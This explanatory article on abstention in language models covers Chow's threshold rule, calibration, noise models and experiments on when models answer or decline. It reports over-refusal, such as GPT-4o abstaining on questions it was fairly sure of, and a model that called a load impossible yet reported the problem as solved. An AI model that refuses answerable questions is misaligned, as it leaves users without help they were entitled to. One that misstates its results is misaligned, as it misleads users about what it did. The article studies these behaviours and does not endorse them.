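# Where learned abstention fails in selective prediction by language models

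## Answering, abstaining and the confidence threshold

In selective prediction, a system may decline to answer some questions. Declining is called abstention, whether a language model writes "I don't know" or a filter withholds an answer the model has already produced. The purpose is to make the remaining answers more reliable. Engineers who built machines for reading printed characters worked on this in the 1950s. A doubtful character went back for another scan or to a person for inspection.

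Abstention has a new use in language models, because a model will often produce a fluent answer whether or not it has learned the fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three popular chatbots what PGGB stands for. One answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another gave an investment fund, and the third answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All were wrong (it is the Production Guild of Great Britain), and nothing in the wording would have warned a reader who did not already know the answer.

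### Ten questions

Suppose a model has answered ten questions, and each answer has a confidence score s, which estimates the chance that the answer is right. The score could be the probability that the model assigned to its own words, a percentage that the model stated when asked, or the output of a small classifier trained to predict correctness. The table lists the answers from the highest score to the lowest. In each row, the last three columns show the results if the system releases that answer and every answer above it.

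| Question | Score | Answer | Coverage | Selective risk | Unconditional error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | right | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 0.94 | right | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| C | 0.91 | wrong | 30% | 33% | 10% |
| D | 0.86 | right | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| E | 0.78 | right | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| F | 0.72 | right | 60% | 17% | 10% |
| G | 0.61 | wrong | 70% | 29% | 20% |
| H | 0.55 | right | 80% | 25% | 20% |
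| I | 0.42 | wrong | 90% | 33% | 30% |
| J | 0.30 | wrong | 100% | 40% | 40% |

The system answers when its score is above the confidence threshold t and abstains when the score is below it. At t = 0.75 it answers A to E. Coverage, the share of all questions that receive an answer, is then 5 in 10. Selective risk, the share of the given answers that are wrong, is 1 in 5. The unconditional error rate, the share of all ten questions that the system answers wrongly, is 1 in 10, which equals coverage times selective risk.

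Raising the threshold can never increase the unconditional error rate, because it only removes answers, but it can increase selective risk. When t rises from 0.70 to 0.90, the system stops releasing three right answers (D, E and F) but still releases the wrong one, C, so the share of released answers that are wrong doubles from 1 in 6 to 1 in 3.

Plain accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, does not show either rate. Kalai and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. But o4-mini answers almost everything and is wrong more than three times in four, while GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes many fewer errors.

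The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold varies. In the example, risk stays at zero for A and B, jumps to 33% at C, falls to 17% by F because D, E and F are correct, then rises unevenly to 40% when the system answers everything. The area under the curve summarizes risk across all thresholds in one number, and a lower area is better because it means a lower average risk. *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks* (Varshney, Mishra and Baral, 2022) uses this area as its overall measure.

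With ten questions, the area is roughly the average of the ten risks, 0.222. A perfect ordering would put the six right answers ahead of the four wrong ones and give 0.113, not zero, because the wrong answers still count once they are included. Random scores would give 0.4 on average. Most of the gap between 0.222 and 0.113 comes from answer C. If C had scored 0.58 instead of 0.91, the area would have been 0.144.

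### Chow's rule

Nothing so far fixes where t should be. That depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. Write p for the correctness probability, the true chance that the model's answer to a question of a given kind is correct. Let a right answer earn 1 − t, let a wrong answer lose t, and let an abstention earn 0. The expected score from answering is

p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t.

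So answering beats abstaining exactly when p is greater than t, which is Chow's rule. By the same algebra, a system that answers when p is below t, or abstains when p is above t, loses the difference between p and t on average. At t = 0.75, answering with p = 0.70 loses 0.05, and answering with p = 0.10 loses 0.65.

Rescaling or shifting the scores doesn't change the rule. Dividing them all by 1 − t gives 1 for a right answer, −t/(1 − t) for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so a threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a penalty of 1, 0.75 to a penalty of 3, and 0.9 to a penalty of 9. Adding t to the original scores instead gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining. If an abstention earns 75% credit, for example, a guess is worth making only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. A leaderboard that gives credit only for right answers corresponds to t = 0, where abstaining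 never scores higher than guessing.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposed stating the threshold and the penalty in the prompt, so that the model can take them into account. (It prints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but the correct value is 3.) Kalai and colleagues then tried this on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four leading models of 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored below zero on the penalty scale, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. A negative score means that selective risk exceeded 1 − t. When the models were offered 75% credit for abstaining (t = 0.75), more than a quarter of each model's answers were still wrong.

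The rule is named after the engineer C. K. Chow, who derived it for character readers in 1957 and worked out its consequences in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). (Chow's t is 1 minus the threshold used here, and his "error rate" is the unconditional one.) If the system knows p exactly, no other rule abstains less often at the same error rate. Chow also showed that each further reduction in errors requires more abstentions than the one before. Raising the threshold slightly above t removes answers that are right with probability t, so removing one error takes 1/(1 − t) abstentions on average. This is two abstentions at t = 0.5 and ten at t = 0.9, where nine of the ten lost answers would have been right.

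Another of the 1970 results is that one can calculate the error rate from the abstention rate at each threshold, without labelled answers. This works when p is exact, because the probabilities then determine the error rate. When they contain estimation errors, even the optimality of a single threshold is lost. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed this in work on classifying remote-sensing images, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of data. A language model supplies s, not p, so whether these results apply to it depends on how s is related to p.

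### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration means that confidence scores match how often answers are correct. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* takes the standard illustration from Dawid (1982). A weather forecaster is calibrated if, for every t, it rains on about a fraction t of the days when the forecast probability of rain was t. A much weaker requirement is that the average forecast match the overall share of rainy days.

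Discrimination is how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly picked right answer has a higher score than a randomly picked wrong one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). The ten answers above form 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The score ranks 19 of these pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.79.

A score can be well calibrated but discriminate poorly, or the reverse. If all ten answers score 0.6 and six are right, calibration is perfect, but the score can't help choose which questions to answer because any threshold releases all of them or none. If every right answer instead scores 0.99 and every wrong answer 0.98, discrimination is perfect, and a threshold of 0.985 removes every error. But a user who treated these scores as probabilities and set t = 0.75 would release all four wrong answers.

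For a given set of answers, discrimination shapes the risk-coverage curve, and calibration determines whether a threshold set in advance lands at the intended point on it. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, needed only a score that ranks answers well, because they chose the threshold afterwards on labelled data. Chow's rule with a stated threshold t also requires the score to be calibrated.

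A model can attempt about as many problems as it can solve and still misjudge which ones those are. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it or hand it to a stronger system. One version of Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned on explanations written by a stronger model, chose to solve 82.4% of the mathematics problems. It could solve 81.8%, counting a problem as solvable if at least one of five attempts succeeded. Yet only 79.0% of its individual decisions were correct. Picking problems at random at the same rate would have been correct about 71% of the time, so the model had learned something, but attempting every problem would have been correct 81.8% of the time. A version trained by reinforcement learning made the correct decision on 87.8% of problems.

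### Mistaken decisions and wrong answers

Under Chow's rule, a system makes a mistake if it answers when p is below t or abstains when p is above t. A mistake in this sense is different from a wrong answer. If t = 0.75 and p = 0.9, the system should answer, even though one such answer in ten will be wrong. At the same threshold, guessing at p = 0.4 is a mistake even if the guess happens to be right.

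For a single question, we can observe a score and an outcome but not p, so the common measures are based on the score and outcome. Over-refusal means abstaining on questions that the model would have answered correctly. In the table, at t = 0.75, that covers F and H. If a system abstains on a hundred questions with p = 0.6, about sixty will count as over-refusals, even though every abstention was sound at that threshold.

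A confident error is a wrong answer whose score is far above the threshold. C, with a score of 0.91, would count as one if the threshold were 0.5. A single confident error is weak evidence of a bad decision, because about nine in a hundred answers with a well-calibrated score of 0.91 are wrong. Telling a bad decision from bad luck requires many answers, grouped by score. If thirty of a hundred answers with a score of 0.91 were wrong, the average p in that group would be 0.7, so the score would overstate p. At t = 0.75, the system would have done better to abstain on the whole group.

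### Three ways to obtain abstention

An external selector is a separate scoring step that decides whether to release an answer the model has already produced. The simplest one thresholds the model's highest output probability. Varshney and colleagues compared it with more elaborate methods on 17 datasets, using the small language model BERT, and found that none of the alternatives consistently beat it. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method while the model is still writing, using a small probe on the model's internal activations to estimate the chance that the final answer will be right. Generation stops when the estimate falls below the value placed on abstaining, which repeats Chow's comparison at every word. On OlympiadBench, a set of hard mathematics problems, a Qwen2.5 model solved 43% of the problems without the probe. With the probe, it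 answered only a tenth of them but got 91% of those right, compared with 75% for the best competing method.

A model can also be trained to abstain, typically by refusal-aware tuning, which fine-tunes it on examples where the target is "I don't know" for questions it gets wrong. Conformal abstention leaves the model unchanged and sets the threshold on held-out labelled questions to control an error rate without assuming a particular form for the data distribution.

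### From a price to a guarantee

Chow's rule requires someone to specify how bad an error is relative to an abstention. Geifman and El-Yaniv doubted that people can usually do this, and gave the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. An alternative is to set a target risk, α, and answer as many questions as possible while keeping selective risk at or below α. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) calls this the bounded-improvement model, as opposed to the cost-based model behind Chow's rule.

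The threshold needed to meet a target risk of α is generally lower than 1 − α, because selective risk is an average over all released answers, and many of them have p well above t. If p were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the system's confidence equalled p on every question, a threshold of t would give coverage 1 − t and selective risk (1 − t)/2. A 10% target would then need t = 0.8, which answers twice as many questions as t = 0.9. The right threshold depends on how p is distributed, and estimating that takes labelled data.

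In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) studied how much coverage a system must give up to guarantee its accuracy. They began with the most demanding case, in which the system must be certain to make no errors and the labels exactly follow one of the rules the learner is considering. Their system answers only where every rule that fits the training data gives the same label. With a finite number of candidate rules, the share of refused cases shrinks in proportion to one over the number of training examples. With infinitely many, there are data distributions, even for linear classifiers, on which any system that guarantees zero risk must refuse every case.

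Geifman and El-Yaniv settled for a small error rate that holds with high probability, and applied the idea to deep image classifiers. Their procedure sorts labelled examples by score and searches for a threshold that keeps a statistical upper bound on selective risk below the target. On ImageNet, it guaranteed with 99.9% probability that the true label would be missing from the network's top five guesses for at most 2% of the images it answered, at almost 60% coverage. In their test results on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, removing each error took more abstentions as the target tightened, as Chow's analysis predicts. It took about two extra abstentions per error removed when the target went from 6% to 5%, and about eleven when it went from 2% to 1%.

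Two questions are harder to settle for language models than for those image classifiers. The first is whether the mistaken decisions fall mostly on questions where the model's confidence is near its threshold, so each mistake does little harm, or on answers given with high confidence. It is also unclear whether training the model to abstain changes that. The second is how many answers a system must withhold to guarantee an error rate when the right threshold can only be estimated.

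## The view that errors gather near the threshold

A system can decide whether to answer without knowing p exactly. If the threshold t is 0.75, a rough estimate is enough when p is 0.95, but the estimate must be very accurate when p is 0.76. One view is that most mistaken decisions therefore fall on questions where p is close to t. The loss from a mistake is only the difference between p and t, so most of these mistakes would also do little harm.

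### Williamson's margin for error

An argument from epistemology suggests that some mistakes near a boundary are unavoidable. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), the philosopher Timothy Williamson argued that people do not always have access to their own states of mind. He called a condition luminous if anyone in it is in a position to know that they are in it, and he argued that even feeling cold, which seems like a good candidate, is not luminous.

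His example, as Srinivasan (2013) sets it out in *Are We Luminous?*, is a woman who wakes at dawn feeling freezing, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon. All morning she attends to whether she feels cold, so if she is in a position to know that she feels cold, she does know it. The change from one millisecond to the next is too small for her to notice.

Suppose that feeling cold is luminous, so that a woman who feels cold at dawn knows that she does. Williamson then applies a margin-for-error principle: if she knows at one moment that she feels cold, she still feels cold a millisecond later. So she feels cold at the second moment, and by luminosity she knows it, which means she feels cold at the third moment too. Repeating these steps implies that she feels cold at noon, when she actually feels hot. One of the assumptions must be false, and Williamson rejects luminosity, concluding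 that at some point in the morning she feels cold and cannot know it.

The principle rests on the idea that knowledge must be safe from error, meaning that the believer couldn't easily have held the same belief falsely in a very similar situation. Someone who decides out of pessimism that her lottery ticket will lose doesn't know that it will, even if she is right, because the balls could easily have fallen another way.

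The lottery example comes from *Luminosity Regained*, where Berker accepts that safety has much in its favour but denies that it yields the margin-for-error principle. Safety rules out false beliefs in nearby cases, but it doesn't require that what one believes be true in all of them. If the woman stopped believing that she felt cold at exactly the moment she stopped feeling cold, she would never believe it falsely, and she could know that she felt cold for as long as she did. The match need not be a coincidence, because feeling cold and believing, after careful attention, that one feels cold may be partly the same thing. Berker objects that Williamson assumes there is no such link, which begs the question against anyone who thinks that feelings are luminous.

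Srinivasan replies that someone who looks at a jar of 1,000 marbles and judges that it holds a lot of them is disposed to judge the same of a jar of 999. Similarly, even if the woman happens to stop believing she has the feeling at the moment it ends, she could easily have believed it a moment longer. And if the feeling and the belief do end together, her confidence still declines gradually, so just after the feeling ends she is almost confident enough to believe she still has it. Srinivasan argues that this near-belief in something false also means she didn't know a moment earlier that she had the feeling, though she seemed to. The argument would not apply to a creature whose confidence dropped suddenly when the feeling ended. Srinivasan thinks it very implausible that people are like that, but treats this as an empirical matter.

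Williamson's argument is about what people can know, so applying it to a language model's confidence goes beyond his claim. Suppose a model's p falls in tiny steps from 0.95 to 0.55 over a series of questions, and the threshold is 0.75. A model that answers at 0.751 will probably also be disposed to answer at 0.749, where it should abstain. Berker's objection has less force here than in the original case, because p depends on which answers are true, which is a fact about the world outside the model. Srinivasan's empirical premise needs to be tested separately for models, because their tendency to answer might either change gradually or jump as p crosses the threshold.

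Even if the extension works, it shows only that some mistakes fall near the threshold, and others could still fall far from it. Concluding that most mistakes fall near the threshold requires an assumption about how large the errors in a confidence score are.

### The noisy-confidence model

The simplest assumption is that the score equals p plus a random error:

s = p + ε,

where ε follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the same for every question. The system answers if s exceeds t.

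If p is above t, the system goes wrong when the error pulls the score down by more than p − t. If p is below t, it goes wrong when the error pushes the score up by more than t − p. A normal distribution is symmetric, so both cases have the same formula:

chance of a wrong decision = Φ(−|p − t|/σ).

Here Φ(x) is the chance that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. At the threshold, the system is wrong half the time. The chance of a mistake falls quickly with distance from the threshold.

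A wrong decision adds a loss of |p − t|, so the expected loss on a question is the probability of a wrong decision multiplied by |p − t|. The table shows the results for σ = 0.1.

| Distance from threshold | Chance of a wrong decision | Cost if wrong | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 31% | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.075 | 23% | 0.075 | 0.017 |
| 0.10 | 16% | 0.10 | 0.016 |
| 0.15 | 7% | 0.15 | 0.010 |
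| 0.20 | 2% | 0.20 | 0.005 |
| 0.30 | 0.1% | 0.30 | 0.0004 |

Mistakes are most common at the threshold, but they cause no loss there, so the expected loss is zero. It peaks a short distance away. To find the peak, write x for |p − t|/σ, so that the expected loss is σxΦ(−x). Its slope is zero where Φ(−x) = xφ(x), with φ the normal density, and this holds at about x = 0.75. The expected loss is therefore highest for questions about three quarters of a standard deviation from the threshold, on either side, and even there it is only about 0.17σ.

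The total loss over all questions has a simple formula. An error of ε in the score has the same effect as moving the threshold by ε. The system then makes the wrong decision on every question between the right threshold and the moved one. If f is the density of questions near t (f = 1 when p is spread evenly between 0 and 1), these make up a share f|ε| of all questions. Their distances from the right threshold run from 0 to |ε|, so they cost |ε|/2 on average. The loss is therefore fε²/2, and averaging over the possible errors gives

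total loss ≈ fσ²/2.

By the same reasoning, the share of questions with a wrong decision is f times the average size of the error, or about 0.8fσ.

With f = 1 and σ = 0.1, the system makes the wrong decision on 8% of questions. These mistakes lower its average score by 0.005 per question, or about 0.06 per mistake. At t = 0.75, where a right answer scores 0.25 and a wrong one scores −0.75, a system with the exact value of p would average 0.031 per question. Noise therefore removes about a sixth of what abstention could achieve.

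About 79% of the mistakes lie within 0.1 of the threshold, but they account for only 52% of the loss. Within 0.2, the figures are 98% and 92%. The returns from improving the score diminish quickly, because halving σ halves the number of mistakes but cuts the loss to a quarter.

The view is strongest in this case, where near-threshold mistakes are frequent but add little loss, either individually or in total. This depends on σ being small and on large errors being as rare as they are under a normal distribution. If the system also answered one question in a hundred with p 0.5 below the threshold, those confident errors would add another 0.005 to the loss, as much as all the other errors combined.

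### Abstention and confidence in four models

A model's decisions can fit this view only if they follow its confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested whether they do in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026). They turned SimpleQA questions into multiple choice, with one correct option and three wrong ones of varying plausibility. For a question about who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, the wrong options ranged from another researcher's name to "Golden Gate". The team used 1,000 questions to calibrate confidence scores and another 1,000 for the experiments.

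The models were GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. The prompts asked for a single number as the answer, without any reasoning first. (A fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained so rarely, at 4%, that the team left it out.)

In the first of four phases, the models had to choose one of the four options. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave its chosen option and rescaled it to match how often answers were right. They also showed each model its own answer in a separate prompt and asked it to pick one of ten verbal ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Because abstaining wasn't yet possible, neither measure could simply reflect a decision to abstain.

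The second phase repeated the questions and added a fifth option, not answering. GPT-4o had answered 63.7% of the questions correctly in the first phase. It now answered 30.0% correctly and 13.4% wrongly, and abstained on 56.6%. The more confident it had been in the first phase, the less often it abstained. Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the abstentions could be explained by a question's difficulty, its topic, or how easily a search could find relevant text. In a statistical model that included confidence and all these factors, the effect of confidence was roughly ten times as large as that of any other.

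They summarized GPT-4o's behaviour with a logistic curve, which has two parameters. The first is the indifference point, the confidence at which the model is equally likely to answer and to abstain, and they put it at about 77%. The second, which they call the policy temperature, is the width of the transition, and it was about 20 points of confidence. On a logistic curve, the chance of abstaining at confidence C is

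1 / (1 + e^((C − 77)/20)).

This gives 73% at 57% confidence and 27% at 97% confidence. The change was gradual, as it must be for the extension of Williamson's argument to hold.

The other models had similar widths, between 18 and 22 points, but very different indifference points: 38% for Gemma, 68% for Qwen and 74% for DeepSeek. GPT-4o's indifference point of 77% is less certain than its width. It comes from a curve that also accounts for other features of the questions. The paper's coefficients for confidence alone put the indifference point near 56%, and on that curve GPT-4o would abstain about 12% of the time at 97% confidence.

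Both curves are much flatter than the one for σ = 0.1. A logistic curve with a width of 20 points corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of about 36 points. In the noisy-confidence model, a question 0.2 from the threshold gets the wrong decision 2% of the time. At the same distance on the 77% curve, GPT-4o makes the less likely choice 27% of the time. The expected loss peaks about 26 points from the threshold. On the upper side of a 77% indifference point, that peak would lie beyond the end of the scale, so the expected loss keeps growing up to full confidence. Mistakes are still most common near the threshold, but they are frequent across most of the range, and the losses from them are no longer small.

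GPT-4o's results support this. It got 69% of the questions it answered right. If it had answered the remaining questions as it did in the first phase, about 60% of those answers would have been right. It declined more than half of the questions, but the difference in accuracy between the two groups was less than ten percentage points.

### What the noise consists of

All the models except DeepSeek always chose the most probable output, so a second run would mostly repeat the first. The word "noise" is therefore misleading, because it suggests that the model decides partly at random. At 57% confidence, GPT-4o abstained on about 73% of questions, which is different from having a 73% chance of abstaining on each one. Some other feature of the questions determined which ones it abstained on.

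In all four models, the verbal confidence rating helped predict abstention even after controlling for the probability of the chosen option. Yet it was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. GPT-4o's verbal ratings had an AUROC of 0.55 on the test questions, hardly better than chance, compared with 0.75 for the rescaled probabilities. In the noisy-confidence model, anything that moves the decision without tracking p counts as noise, even if it isn't random, and that includes a weakly informative self-assessment.

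Models might base abstention on something better than either measure. Agolli (2026) argues in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* that an AI agent's process for keeping or dropping its conclusions may draw on signs of good reasoning that its self-assessment cannot use. Such an agent could do well to keep a conclusion that it judges unjustified, and an outside observer who saw only its stated confidence would mistake its skill for noise.

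Kumaran and colleagues looked for such hidden information in Gemma by training probes on its internal activations from just before it answered. The activations predicted abstention well beyond what both confidence measures could explain, so its decisions depended on something more. But when the team isolated the information about correctness in the activations that the two measures didn't capture, it did not predict abstention (AUROC 0.51). The correctness probe was weak (AUROC 0.59), so it could have missed something. On this evidence, though, the extra influence didn't improve Gemma's decisions.

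### Changing confidence from inside

A correlation between confidence and abstention doesn't prove that one causes the other, so in the third phase the researchers changed Gemma's activations directly. They took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly. It strongly favored its answer over abstaining on 25 of them, and only slightly favored its answer on the other 25. The researchers subtracted the second group's average activations from the first group's, then shifted the model's activations on 500 other questions by positive and negative multiples of this difference.

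The abstention rate was about 28% without intervention, rose to 66.5% under the strongest push towards low confidence, and fell to 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence. The team attributed about 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from the abstention option to the answers, and 26% to a change in how a given level of confidence translated into abstention.

This is good evidence that changing a model's activations can make it abstain more or less often. It is less clear that the intervention changed only the model's confidence. The researchers chose the two groups of questions by how much the model preferred its answer to abstaining, so the difference in activations between the groups may partly encode the choice to abstain.

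The extra answers were also only a little worse than the others. As coverage rose from 33.5% to 93%, accuracy on answered questions fell from 59.2% to 53.7%, which means the added answers were right about half the time. The intervention moved Gemma a long way along a nearly flat risk-coverage curve.

### Following an instructed threshold

In the fourth phase, the prompt stated the threshold, T%, and instructed the model to silently estimate the probability that its answer was correct. The model was to answer if the estimate was above T% and otherwise choose the fifth option, which now meant asking an all-knowing adviser. T ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of 10, which gave 11,000 decisions per model, or slightly fewer for Qwen.

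All four models abstained more as T rose. To describe how well they followed the instruction, Kumaran and colleagues calculated the instructed threshold at which a model with a given confidence is equally likely to answer and to abstain:

even-odds threshold = scale × confidence + shift.

A model that followed the instruction exactly would have a scale of 1 and a shift of 0, so at a threshold of 80% it would be equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was 80%. The policy temperature again measures the width of the transition, now in points of the instructed threshold.

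| Model | Scale | Shift | Policy temperature | Even-odds threshold at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | −97.6 | 31.0 | 46% |
| Qwen 80B | 1.49 | −52.3 | 29.3 | 67% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 | −8.5 | 39.3 | 76% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | +1.0 | 16.6 | 54% |

GPT-4o was far too cautious. When it was 80% confident and told to answer above 60%, it would abstain more than half the time. On the fitted line, it would also abstain that often at any confidence below about 54%, even with a threshold of zero. Raising the threshold by ten percentage points increased its accuracy on answered questions by only about 1.1 points.

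DeepSeek answered too readily on questions of average difficulty, where its coefficients put the even-odds threshold at about 96%. The published figures give 76%, which makes it look almost perfectly adjusted, but the table leaves out the formula's term for how easy each question is. Leaving it out amounts to setting the term to its value for questions that GPT-4o never got right.

### Blurred and displaced thresholds

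These results mix two faults. A threshold is blurred if the system answers some questions and abstains on others over a range of p around the right value. It is displaced if the system switches from abstaining to answering at the wrong value, however sharply it switches.

The noisy-confidence model has only blur, but displacement is easy to add. Suppose that the system's threshold is off by b on average, and that noise with standard deviation σ comes on top. The loss from moving a threshold grows with the square of the distance, so

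total loss ≈ f(σ² + b²)/2.

A sharp threshold at 0.85, when the right threshold is 0.75, therefore reduces performance as much as a blurred one centered at 0.75 with σ = 0.1. With the sharp threshold, the system's only mistake is to abstain on every question with p between 0.75 and 0.85. With the blurred one, it abstains on some questions it should answer and answers some it should abstain on.

Anyone with labelled answers can correct a displaced threshold by changing one number. Reducing blur instead requires a score that better separates right answers from wrong ones, or a system that makes better use of the score it has.

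GPT-4o's threshold was both displaced and blurred. At an instructed threshold of 75%, it needed about 96% confidence to be as likely to answer as to abstain, a displacement of 21 points. Its policy temperature of 31 points of instructed threshold is equivalent to 17 points of confidence, or a standard deviation of about 31 points. If we take its rescaled confidence as p, blur accounts for roughly two thirds of the loss, so correcting the displacement alone would leave most of the problem in place. This estimate is rough because the formula assumes that questions extend evenly on both sides of the threshold, and with a spread this wide they run into the limits of 0 and 1.

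Displacement also depends on the prompt's wording. Under the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and chose the one under which Gemma abstained every time at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's scale and shift in the table describe its behaviour under that paraphrase only. An operator who changed the prompt would have to measure the displacement again.

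### How far the evidence reaches

Kumaran and colleagues' experiments support part of the view. Abstention rises gradually as confidence falls, and mistakes relative to the model's own threshold become rarer with distance from it. The experiments give less support to the claim that these mistakes do little harm, because the transition from answering to abstaining was so wide. They also compare decisions with confidence, not with p, so they cannot be used to determine how often the confidence itself was badly wrong.

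Another problem with the free-choice phase is that its prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option and added that it was "better to be safe than sorry", although every question had a correct option. The warning could have led a model to abstain in case no option was correct, which would raise its indifference point and might widen the transition. But the prompts with a stated threshold had no such warning, and GPT-4o's transition was about as wide with them (17 points of confidence, compared with 20 in the free-choice phase), so the warning probably doesn't explain most of the transition's width.

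Multiple choice is also an unusual setting, since most users ask open questions, where a model has no list of options to choose from. All four models are old by the standards of late 2026, and they answered without reasoning.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, tested twelve more recent models on a related problem. They asked for engineering calculations about steel beams and spinning disks, with the load or speed set a known distance above or below the point of collapse or bursting. Beyond that point some of the requested quantities don't exist, so the model should decline. This boundary is a physical limit rather than a confidence threshold, but the experimenters know exactly how far each question lies from it.

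Some models had almost no blur. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs, including some only 0.01% beyond the limit, and never rejected a possible one. On one set of beams, Fable 5.1 rejected none of the six designs that were 0.03% beyond the limit and all six that were 0.1% beyond it, although its separate calculations of the limit were more precise than that. This looks like a sharp threshold set very slightly beyond the true limit, perhaps to allow for rounding. The model didn't apply this threshold everywhere, because it missed some larger violations in other sets.

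Opus 5, by contrast, rejected only 1 of the 20 impossible beams in the main set, though some of them had loads 30% beyond collapse. Six of the beams were impossible under either reading of an ambiguous detail in the problem, and it rejected only one of those. Poor calculation can't explain this, since no model's median error in computing the limit exceeded 0.014%. Some of Opus 5's replies stated that the load was too high but still reported the problem as solved. When Yang and Wang asked only whether new designs were feasible, it rejected every impossible one, including those it had accepted when asked for a full answer.

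The noisy-confidence model doesn't explain mistakes far from the threshold. It assumes that the system compares its estimate with the threshold on every question and errs only because the estimate is inexact. Opus 5 could estimate the limit very precisely, but it often didn't act on the comparison in its full answers, so it made mistakes far from the threshold as well as close to it.

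## The view that the serious errors are confident ones

A second view is that most of the harm comes from errors where the score is far above the threshold but p is low, like answer C in the ten-question example. A system can make these errors even if it compares its score with the threshold correctly on every question. Moving the threshold can't fix them, because the score ranks the answers wrongly.

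Suppose that a group of answers all have the same high score, but p is close to 0 for a share m of them and close to 1 for the rest. No threshold can separate them, so the system must release the whole group or withhold it. Under the scoring behind Chow's rule, releasing the group loses t on each wrong answer, and withholding it gives up 1 − t on each right one. Even if the operator makes the better choice, the loss per question compared with knowing p is about

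min(mt, (1 − m)(1 − t)).

With m = 0.2 and t = 0.75, the loss is 0.15. In the noisy-confidence model with σ = 0.1, the expected loss was at most 0.017 at any distance from the threshold.

Recalibrating the scores doesn't recover this loss, because the right and wrong answers would still share a score. If the operator withholds every answer with that score, the confident errors disappear, but the right answers become over-refusals.

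### False associations and recalled facts

Such groups could arise from how models learn facts. "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" often appear together in text, so a model may learn a strong link between them and answer that Obama was born in Chicago, when he was born in Honolulu. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gave this example and tested whether such errors resemble correct recall inside the model.

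The researchers tested the base versions of LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, which have not been trained as chat assistants, on 12,293 questions about the father, mother, spouse or birth date of people listed in Wikidata. For each wrong answer, they blocked the model's attention to the person's name and measured how much its output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, the answer depended strongly on the name, and they called it an associated hallucination (here, a subject-linked error). The other errors were unlinked. For example, a model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston may say that she was born in Portland without drawing much on her name.

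LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 subject-linked errors and 7,381 unlinked errors. Subject-linked errors were 16% of all errors. This share depends on the cut-off, which is strict enough that some correct answers would also fail it.

Inside the model, subject-linked errors looked much like correct recall. The internal representation of the name was about as strong for subject-linked errors as for right answers, but about 5% weaker in the middle layers for unlinked errors. In later layers, the states from which the model produced its answer varied widely from question to question for both right answers and subject-linked errors, but clustered together for unlinked errors. Some of the resemblance follows from the definition, because the team sorted the errors using attention to the name. But directly corrupting the representations of the name and of the last word also affected right answers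 and subject-linked errors similarly.

The table shows how well several signals separated each kind of error from right answers in LLaMA, measured by AUROC.

| Signal | Unlinked errors | Subject-linked errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Agreement across five samples | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
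| Probe on the name's representation | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on the last word's representation | 0.93 | 0.69 |

Suppose a selector removed every unlinked error and kept every right answer, but could not distinguish subject-linked errors from right answers. It would answer 40% of the questions, and 29% of its answers would be wrong. At t = 0.75, it would do better by abstaining on every question.

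These errors are confident only relative to the right answers. An AUROC of 0.49 means the errors and the right answers have similar probabilities, which need not be close to 1. The errors were more common for well-known people. In the least popular third of the scale, 1% of answers were subject-linked errors and 94% were unlinked errors. At the most popular end, the figures were 14% and 34%, so a system that mostly answers questions about famous people would make many more subject-linked errors.

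### A test of refusal training

If a model's internal states barely distinguish these errors from recalled facts, training it to refuse them should be difficult. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced unlinked errors and to keep answering 1,000 that it had answered correctly. They then tested it on 200 new questions from each of three groups. It refused 82% of those that had produced unlinked errors, 28% of those that had produced subject-linked errors, and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. It was therefore no more likely to refuse questions that had produced subject-linked errors than questions it had answered correctly.

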